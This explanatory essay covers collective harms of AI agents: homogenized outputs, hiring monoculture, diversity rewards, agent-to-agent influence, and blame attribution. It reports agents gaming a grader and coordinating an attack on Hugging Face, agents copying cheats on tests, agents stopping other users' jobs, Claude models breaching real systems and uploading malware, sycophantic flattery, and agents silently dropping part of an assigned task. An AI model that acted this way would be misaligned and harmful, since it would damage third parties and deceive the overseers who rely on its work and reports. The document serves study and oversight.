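An agent can treat everyone equally and still do harm by giving everyone similar output. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI ideas. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by about 8% and of usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9%. Less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were roughly a tenth more similar to one another than stories written alone.

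Each writer had good reason to accept the help, and a reviewer who graded the stories one by one would have recommended it to everybody. An editor filling a magazine issue with the stories might have disagreed. Inferring that the collection improved because each story did would be an atomistic fallacy.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. Wenger and Kenett (2025), quoted in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one built on "time is a river" and a smaller one on time as a weaver. "Time is a river" is a good answer on its own, and no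 reviewer would fail it.

The effect may already be measurable in science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same work engaged less with one another. One explanation is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers to the same established problems.

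This evidence is weaker than an experiment because productive scientists may take up new tools sooner, which would account for part of the threefold difference. Most of the papers also predate language-model agents and used older kinds of machine learning. The narrowing is small, and a field that produces far more papers on slightly fewer topics might still learn more overall. Still, the study shows that every scientist can gain while science as a whole loses breadth, which someone who tracked only individual careers would miss.

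### Ten employers and one agent

Similar outputs do more damage when they are mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to all ten. If the employers err independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same agent with the same criteria, the chance is 20%, because they all reject the same applicants.

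In one intermediate case, applicants differ in how likely the employers are to misjudge them, so that any two employers' errors have a correlation of 0.2. A beta-binomial model, like the one that assigned each user their own incident rate, gives the middle row of the table.

| Relation between the employers' errors | Each employer's error rate | Average wrong rejections out of ten | Chance of ten wrong rejections |
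|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 20% | 2 | 1 in 530 |
| One shared agent | 20% | 2 | 1 in 5 |

An auditor who visited any of these employers would measure the same 20%, and the total number of wrong rejections is the same in all three rows. The rows differ in how those rejections are distributed, from a few each for many people to all of them falling on a few people. A modest correlation is enough to make complete exclusion about 18,000 times as common, so the problem can arise even when the employers don't share one agent.

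Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed that it can hurt employers as well. In their model, two firms hire in turn, each taking the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. Each can make its own ranking or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own. When the firms rank separately, the second may spot a strong candidate whom the first underrated, but when both use the algorithm, the second takes the next name on the same list and repeats any mistake. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together make worse hires than if neither used it.

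### How correlated the errors are

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong ones. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models become more accurate, they may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

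The researchers also had 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions, then simulated a market in which firms filling the same kind of job each interview their top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees independently at random, they would have left out 0.3%. If all 20 had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people and left out 75%.

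Not all of that 20% is error, since some applicants are poor matches and good judges would agree about them. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate agreement about qualifications from shared bias. They asked ten models from different companies to choose between two realistic applicants for the same job, and varied one applicant's apparent race, sex and age. They tested two versions of each model, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to act as an assistant. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other applicant most of the time.

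That further training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, compared with about 1% if every model had chosen at random. Most of the increase seems to reflect better judgment, because the trained models relied more on skills and experience and so agreed more. But they also became 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, with eight of the ten models shifting in that direction. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Disparity and uniformity compound each other, because a bias shared by all ten models can keep an older applicant out of every job instead of just one.

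In the pymetrics data, which come from actual use, 4% of applicants who sought ten positions got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so ten independent decisions at that rate would have excluded only about 1 applicant in 6,000. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and still found more applicants rejected from every position than it predicted, regardless of how many positions they sought. They then ran the same check on an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that a baseline of independent decisions predicted the rejections accurately.

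The researchers couldn't measure how good the applicants were, so they can't say how many of the exclusions were mistakes. When they ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But an applicant who applied to a realistic range of jobs needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

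*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much exclusion follows from a shared algorithm. If firms fill their vacancies in turn from one ranking, the first firm's rejects move up the list for the second, so rejection by one doesn't imply rejection by all. Peng and Garg, whose argument Kim and colleagues summarize, add that about as many people get jobs whether or not firms share an algorithm, and that those with several offers can choose the job they like best. These arguments apply to employers who rank applicants and hire until their vacancies are full. They don't apply to the ten-employer example, where the agent rejects anyone below a fixed standard, or to lending, where a bank has no vacancies to fill and can refuse any applicant.

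No employer can detect a monoculture from its own records. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standard audits that compare decisions across firms, and that firms train models on their own data instead of the same public datasets. The audits require someone to link one person's applications to different companies, which raises the same privacy problem as the search for misuse campaigns.

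### Rewarding a set instead of an output

Training normally gives each output its own reward. If a model produces output y with probability π(y) and the reward for it is r(y), training raises the average

expected reward = Σ π(y) r(y)

A model gets the highest possible average reward by always producing an output with the highest reward. If "time is a river" scores 8.0 and every other metaphor scores 7.9, the best policy is to answer "time is a river" every time. If several metaphors tie at 8.0, using all of them scores no higher than repeating one. No scoring rule of this kind can reward variety, because it gives the thousandth copy of an output the same score as the first. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which preserves some of that model's variety but doesn't reward any more.

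A reward for a set of outputs can cover more than a reward for a single output. Suppose a program crashes, and the cause is a bad cache 60% of the time and a bad clock 40% of the time. An agent proposes a fix for one of these causes each time it runs, and the developer can run the agent twice and try both proposals.

| Agent's policy | Chance that one proposal works | Chance that at least one of two works |
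|---|---|---|
| Always fix the cache | 60% | 60% |
| Fix the cache 60% of the time and the clock 40% | 52% | 76% |

Rewarding each proposal separately favors the first policy, because mixing lowers the success rate to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Rewarding the pair if either proposal works favors the second policy. Training can extend this preference to single outputs by crediting each one with the reward the set would lose without it, so a second copy of the same fix gets no credit.

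Stories have no right answer, so the reward needs a measure of difference, for instance

reward for a set = average quality + λ × average difference between its members

where λ determines how much quality the developer would give up for variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the two instead. They sample several responses to one prompt, use a classifier to decide which of them amount to the same response, and give the most reward to good responses unlike the rest. A strange but poor response earns little. The resulting models did better on both quality and novelty than models they trained on quality alone.

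The developer still has to define what counts as different. If the measure compares words, a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing one idea ten times. The developer also has to choose which responses to compare. Rewarding variety among ten responses to one prompt encourages a model to vary those ten, but ten companies could each train this way and end up with models that produce the same ten ideas.

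### When everyone should get the same answer

Some answers should be the same for everyone. If 1,000 people ask for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, they should all get the same correct figure, and rewarding the model for varied answers would train it to give some of them a wrong one. Fairness also requires some uniformity, since an employer that gave identical applicants different answers would be arbitrary. An overseer therefore has to specify what should vary. In medical advice, the dose should be constant for patients in the same condition, while the explanation can suit the reader. In fiction, plots should vary while spelling stays constant.

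The case for uniform medical advice depends on the advice being correct. If a shared source recommends the wrong dose, everyone gets that dose. When doctors err separately, each mistake harms fewer people, and another doctor may correct it. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 20% of patients who have it. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in 4% of those patients. If both rely on the same model, that rises to 20%, because the second doctor, though as accurate as before, misses the same patients as the first.

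An overseer who uses one model to check another faces the same risk. Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Even if the users of a medical agent need identical answers, the people responsible for it need reviewers whose errors differ from the agent's.

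## Harms that arise when agents influence one another

Ten employers that use the same agent will reject the same applicants even if the copies of the agent never communicate. When copies can communicate, one copy's mistake can also change what the others do. Suppose one of the delivery company's refund agents writes in a shared file that claims under $15 need no identity check, and the agents that read the note stop checking. A tester who ran each agent alone, with an empty file, would have seen them all check every user's identity.

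An interaction harm is a bad outcome that depends on what agents do to or learn from each other, so testing each agent alone does not predict it. For example, the refund agents learn from a note to skip identity checks. Agents can also interfere directly, as when one cancels a job that another has started. An overspent budget is not an interaction harm if the agents would have paid the same refunds without any contact. The employers' identical rejections are not one either, because they come from the shared model and criteria. An overseer can check for interaction harm by running the agents again without contact. The overspending and identical rejections would remain, but the agents would no longer skip identity checks.

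### Influence and similarity

Logs alone often don't show whether one agent influenced another or both responded to the same cause. Suppose many pairs of agents work on programming problems, with both agents in a pair given the same problem and no contact between them. Each agent cheats 90% of the time on the half of the problems that are easy to cheat on, and 2% of the time on the rest. Among agents whose partner cheated, 88% cheat too, compared with 10% of the others. This gap arises because a partner's cheating is a sign that the problem is easy to cheat on, but it can look like contagion.

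The observed gap between agents with and without a cheating partner has two parts:

observed gap = effect of seeing the cheat + gap that would exist anyway

Random assignment makes the second part zero on average. An experimenter flips a coin for each agent and shows a planted cheat only to those that get heads. The flip doesn't depend on the problem's difficulty, so about half of each group faces an easy problem. If seeing the cheat has no effect, both groups cheat about 46% of the time. Any difference between the groups larger than chance would explain is caused by seeing the cheat.

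Contact between agents can spoil such an experiment. If an agent that got tails reads the work of one that got heads, it sees the cheat too. The experimenter therefore has to assign whole teams that can't reach each other, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of teams than to the number of agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

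OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages, and some found that they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and by July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grading worked.

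A single transcript could show that an agent was knowingly breaking the rules. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. A reviewer could fail that episode without knowing about any other, whereas when refunds exceed a budget, every refund may be correct. A monitor that read each run as it happened and could stop it might have ended the attack one agent at a time.

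Reviewers had to read the transcripts together to see the scale of the attack and how the agents divided the work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 runs METR sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. Someone who read only one of those nine would have seen requests from a few peers but not the plan involving hundreds of agents.

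The group also got results that no agent could have got alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't watch the grading. Some agents arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after they had submitted, and one of them revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from them. The agents worked hardest to get around a review of how they had obtained their answers, but there was no such review. METR cautions that the agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period it studied, and that it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped.

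The agents behaved alike partly because about 95% of them ran on the same research model and all had the same kind of task. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and another did so about five hours later, apparently without having seen the first. This looks like the same model producing the same idea twice. Influence did occur later, when an agent inspected an existing mailbox and copied the idea.

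The timing of the attack also suggests that the agents influenced one another. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed there that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, while the model and the tasks stayed the same. The agents also shared a motive. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader, while 25 were following an assignment or a division of labor. Nobody assigned agents at random to see the board, so the records can't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face without it.

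METR describes several weaknesses in the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that don't match what the agent did, though the mismatches METR found were small. Most transcripts are also missing a little of the agent's activity. Because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The number of messages is more reliable than the findings about motives, because it comes from a direct copy of the board, while the findings about motives rest on the AI agents' interpretations.

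### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid tested influence directly in 17 experiments, including the networks of 256 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

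When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two figures come from teams that produced their own cheats, so part of the gap may be due to problems that tempted everyone on a team. Vaid removed that explanation in other experiments by planting a cheat in the record, controlling which agents saw it, and changing one feature at a time. Among agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% cheated with no cheat in the record and 96% cheated with one accepted cheat. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The effect for GPT-5.6 Luna is therefore about 52 percentage points, which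 is very large but well short of the 90 points suggested by the live teams.

The common cause of the 44% is probably a sentence telling agents in teams that code passing the visible tests would be labeled accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without it. A developer who saw a whole team cheat in its first round might suspect that the agents had influenced each other, when they had only read the same instructions.

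Correct verdicts on single episodes did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an overseer could delete rejected work from the record, but did not test this.

Warnings helped more when they came before the cheat was approved. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one labeled "accepted". Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

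### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also do worse together than alone without copying any misconduct. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent divided the work and the other eight each wrote part of the program. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

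With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, are thus a poor guide to how a team will behave.

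Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it if they discovered this. Each of the eight agents might have written its own part exactly as asked, so a reviewer reading that agent's transcript could reasonably approve its work.

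The gap averaged 24.1 points across models. It fell to 3.9 points when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent in a run had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix, so these three behaviors account for about 84% of the gap. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because nobody assigned runs to test or not to test. The AI model that labeled the behaviors also had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels, though it had to support each one with a quotation. The behaviors explained the gap less clearly in the recommender task.

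Experiments that changed how the team worked provide better evidence. Group chats and having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. This returned teams to about the level of single agents in the sepsis task, and on most models in the recommender task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

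### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each served a different user but shared something they all needed. Its 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, and group orders and bookings. Each scenario compared a team of separate agents with one coordinator that served everyone.

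The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. When researchers shared a computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%, and agents that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

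Some agents harmed other agents' users. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without agreement about 4 to 7 times per run, while agents built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario. An overseer who looked only at the group's total score would therefore reward the interference, even though some users lost work they had asked for.

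Part of the gap arises because the coordinator sees every request, while each separate agent starts with only one. In the clinic scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol, separate agents booked patients successfully 92.8% of the time and the coordinator 96.8% when each urgent patient gave all the facts in one call. When the facts arrived over several calls, the rates were 56.9% and 92.6%. Scattered information therefore seems to explain most of the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol's teams. With Opus 5, the gap was 12 to 14 points in both cases, so it had another cause. Its agents often had the facts but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

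More communication doesn't always help agents succeed. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% of the time with them.

### An agent, a message or a design?

After a failure, an overseer usually wants to know which agent caused it. Researchers often look for the "decisive error". Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, define it as

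k* = the earliest step k at which some correct action would have allowed the run to succeed

The responsible agent is the one that took step k*. This definition works well if one agent misreads a table and the others rely on its figure, but less well if several agents could have prevented the failure. In the sepsis task, the manager might be responsible under this definition because its plan gave nobody the job of testing the program, although any of the other eight agents could have tested it. If 700 agents join an attack, correcting one still leaves 699, so there may be no decisive error.

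An alternative is to change one thing, rerun the system and see whether the failure goes away. The experiments above include an example for each kind of cause.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Use another model, with the same messages and team | With an accepted cheat in view, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did |
| A message | Alter the message, with the same model and team | A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68% |
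| The team's design | Change roles or procedures, with the same model | Making agents read their messages before placing a group order raised success from 46% to 73% |

In the last example, Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders and bookings in which Opus 5 agents had ignored one user's explicit request. The agents honored the request in 73% of reruns with the new procedure, but also in 46% of reruns with nothing changed, because agents don't always behave the same way. Without the unchanged reruns, the whole 73% might have seemed to be due to the new procedure.

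A failure can meet more than one of these tests. Vaid could prevent cheating by changing either the model or the message, so both were causes. Which cause an overseer should address depends on what each party can change. The model's developer can train it to resist bad examples, while the company that runs the team can stop the team's record from labeling cheats as accepted.

Sometimes the cause lies entirely outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and its environment before blaming an agent, which "is sometimes the wrong causal unit". In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might have prevented the collaboration without changing the model, by removing the impossible tasks or giving each agent its own package store. Either change would have been quicker than training a new model, though it wouldn't excuse the agents' conduct.

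These tests require control over the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that agents from different organizations can cause failures that none of those organizations can control alone. A restaurant whose agent deals with a delivery company's agent can't swap that agent's model or read its full transcripts.

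### How accurately software assigns blame

Rerunning every failure is expensive, so researchers have built tools that analyze a failed run to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on Who&When, a common benchmark of 184 failed runs with labeled causes. The paper's own method, which maps how each step used the results of earlier ones, was the most accurate, identifying the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. A developer who used it to decide which agent to retrain would pick the wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

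Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step 80.3% of the time. On the 89 of those runs used to test blame between agents, it named the right agent 85.4% of the time. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark consists of successful runs that failed after an error was inserted, so the cause of each failure is known.

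But a tool could score well on inserted errors by noticing that a step looks out of place, which would not help it find mistakes that agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined runs from the two agent systems in the benchmark that record reasoning. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the altered step in 95–100% of these runs.

People can also disagree about which step caused a failure. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, labeled 170 failed runs by hand and looked for the first failure from which the agents never recovered. In one run from the Who&When benchmark, they found that the agents had recovered from the step marked as decisive and failed because of a later one. A tool that chose the later step would be marked wrong on Who&When.

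The labeling took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per run. At that pace, the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would take almost 480 hours, and most of them are far longer than the benchmark runs. The benchmarks also assume that each failure has a decisive step, so even a perfect score would not show that a tool could explain a failure involving hundreds of agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends treating a tool's answer as a proposal that a person accepts, revises or leaves undecided. An overseer could use such proposals to choose which agent, message or procedure to change first in a rerun.

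## The case for judging single episodes

Some of the most serious known failures of AI agents took place within a single run, though misuse campaigns, slow changes in a user, gaps between groups and cheating that spreads between agents give overseers reasons to compare episodes. People who favor judging single episodes can argue that some acts are too serious for overseers to wait for a count, and that averages hide whom an agent hurts and how. They can also argue that people should answer only for their own conduct, and that comparing episodes requires keeping records of what people did.

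### One act can be enough

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public software library that most Python programs draw on. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

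In each attack, a single instance of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target, but each run was a breach by itself. A reviewer who reads the Mythos 5 transcript can tell from it alone that the upload was unacceptable.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in July 2026, in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) by the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent offered an open-source project a bug fix containing hidden malicious code, then used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of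 its 43 runs. The 112 runs that stayed within bounds do not excuse the attack on the open-source project.

Changes in rates also take time to detect. The statistical alarm that could have exposed Harold Shipman takes about four weeks to detect a doubling in a customer's incidents from three to six a week. That is fast enough to catch a rise in mistaken refunds, but it would not have stopped malicious software that 15 systems had already installed.

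METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from published documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44. But METR could list only cases that someone had already noticed and described. Such a catalog would also leave out a budget that was overspent without any agent acting against anyone's intention.

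Single transcripts give early warning only if someone reads them in time. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

Reading a model's reasoning can also lead to the wrong verdict. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic later ran new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that read the model's reasoning after the fact caught the other incidents but missed this one, because they also accepted the claim that the surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably.

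Even a correct verdict on one run doesn't show what the model usually does. Anthropic's researchers restarted the runs from various points, sometimes after editing the evidence the model saw. One model had stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the restarted runs, so stopping may have been luck. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The original transcript proved the harm, but repeated runs were needed to show that the newer models were less likely to cause it.

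The argument from severity covers only severe acts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder ones, such as using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. One such workaround may deserve only a note. If such workarounds appeared in 5% of episodes, they would suggest that the model doesn't treat its limits as binding, and the rate would matter more than any one case.

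### What an average can hide

Suppose a new version of an assistant raises satisfaction from 7.0 to 7.3 out of 10 for 98% of its users and lowers it from 7.0 to 2.0 for the other 2%. Average satisfaction rises to about 7.2. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and 2% of that many users is 10 million people.

An overseer could detect this drop without reading any conversations, by looking at the lowest scores as well as the average. But the overseer could not tell from the scores what had gone wrong, and would miss replies that users liked but that were bad for them. Users seem to have liked such replies from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

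OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update. The update flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests and compared the reactions of a small number of users who had the new version with those of other users. Both results looked good. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new version, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

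OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable metrics and completed the release on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. One likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone.

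The case is strong evidence that a company should not let favorable aggregate results overrule people who have used the model closely. It is weaker evidence for judging single episodes, because the testers formed their impression over many conversations, and no single conversation seems to have revealed the fault to them. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, which would have measured the fault directly but still in aggregate.

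A second case, from Anthropic's August report, fits the argument better. A commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), describes an experiment in which several Claude agents looked for training data that would seem harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook, and a program scored their datasets. One agent became uneasy about designing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate but decided to refine known techniques instead of looking for new ones, and it wrote this in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same.

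The scores continued to look normal because the agents were still producing datasets. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the refusal, a single sentence showing that the agents had given up on half of the task. The program could not detect this because it measured only the quality of what the agents submitted.

Reading the agents' reasoning earlier would have caught the problem sooner, but the reader needed a reason to look. Here the reason was that progress seemed slow, which is a judgment about many episodes. A monitor that read every agent's reasoning could have caught the first refusal before progress slowed.

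Commentators disagree on what the case shows about the agents. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that it was a failure of process and perhaps of trust, rather than of the model's values, because a model might reasonably hesitate to invent ways of corrupting other models. On this view, Claude should have been free to refuse openly. Either way, Anthropic needed to know that its agents had stopped doing part of the work, and the scores did not show it.

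### Sanctions and other people's behavior

A user who loses an account because similar users often lie has grounds to complain even if the statistics are right. The sanction may rest on the ecological fallacy, but the argument from fairness doesn't depend on that. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid, and no tickets to show who they were. The probability that any given spectator had not paid is 50.1%. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false, yet it seems unjust to order a spectator to pay on this evidence.

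One explanation is that the number of spectators would have been almost the same whether or not this person had paid, while a guard would probably not have reported seeing someone climb the fence if that person had walked in through the gate. Similarly, the rate of false claims among new accounts barely depends on what any one new user did, but a user would not have two refunds for the same dish without claiming twice.

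This is an objection to using other people's episodes to sanction someone, but not to reviewing that person's own episodes together. The EU's Digital Services Act makes much the same distinction for online platforms. Before a platform suspends someone who frequently posts clearly illegal content, it has to warn them and assess the case individually. It must consider how many such items the person posted, what share of all their posts these were, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. The first two factors are a count and a rate, but only of the person's own acts. Anthropic already publishes reports on enforcement and complaints under this law for some features of Claude.ai.

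The argument from fairness also applies to some per-episode review. A classifier that gives a transcript a 90% chance of being harmful bases that score on how often similar transcripts, mostly from other people, were harmful in its training data. A company that suspends a user because of the score alone is still acting on the rate for a group of similar transcripts. A reviewer who opens the transcript and finds the courier's photograph of a delivered dish has evidence about this user's claim.

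Using a group's rate only to choose which claims to check still burdens honest people. If a delivery company holds all refunds to new accounts for a day, honest new users wait longer for their money. But a one-day delay is much easier to justify than a ban, and the company can lift it for a user as soon as that user's own record warrants it.

### Keeping and linking records

A company can run a classifier on a request and then delete it, but to compare a user's episodes it has to store something about each one and know which belong together. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which will affect customers who had chosen to have nothing kept. The blog predicts that some heavily regulated customers will leave.

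Anthropic wants to detect cyberattacks and attempts to develop biological weapons when they are spread over many requests. It has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer's own systems. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, so keeping customers' records sometimes protects those same customers. A 30-day limit also restricts joint review, which could cover a month of refunds but not a user who becomes dependent on an assistant over a year.

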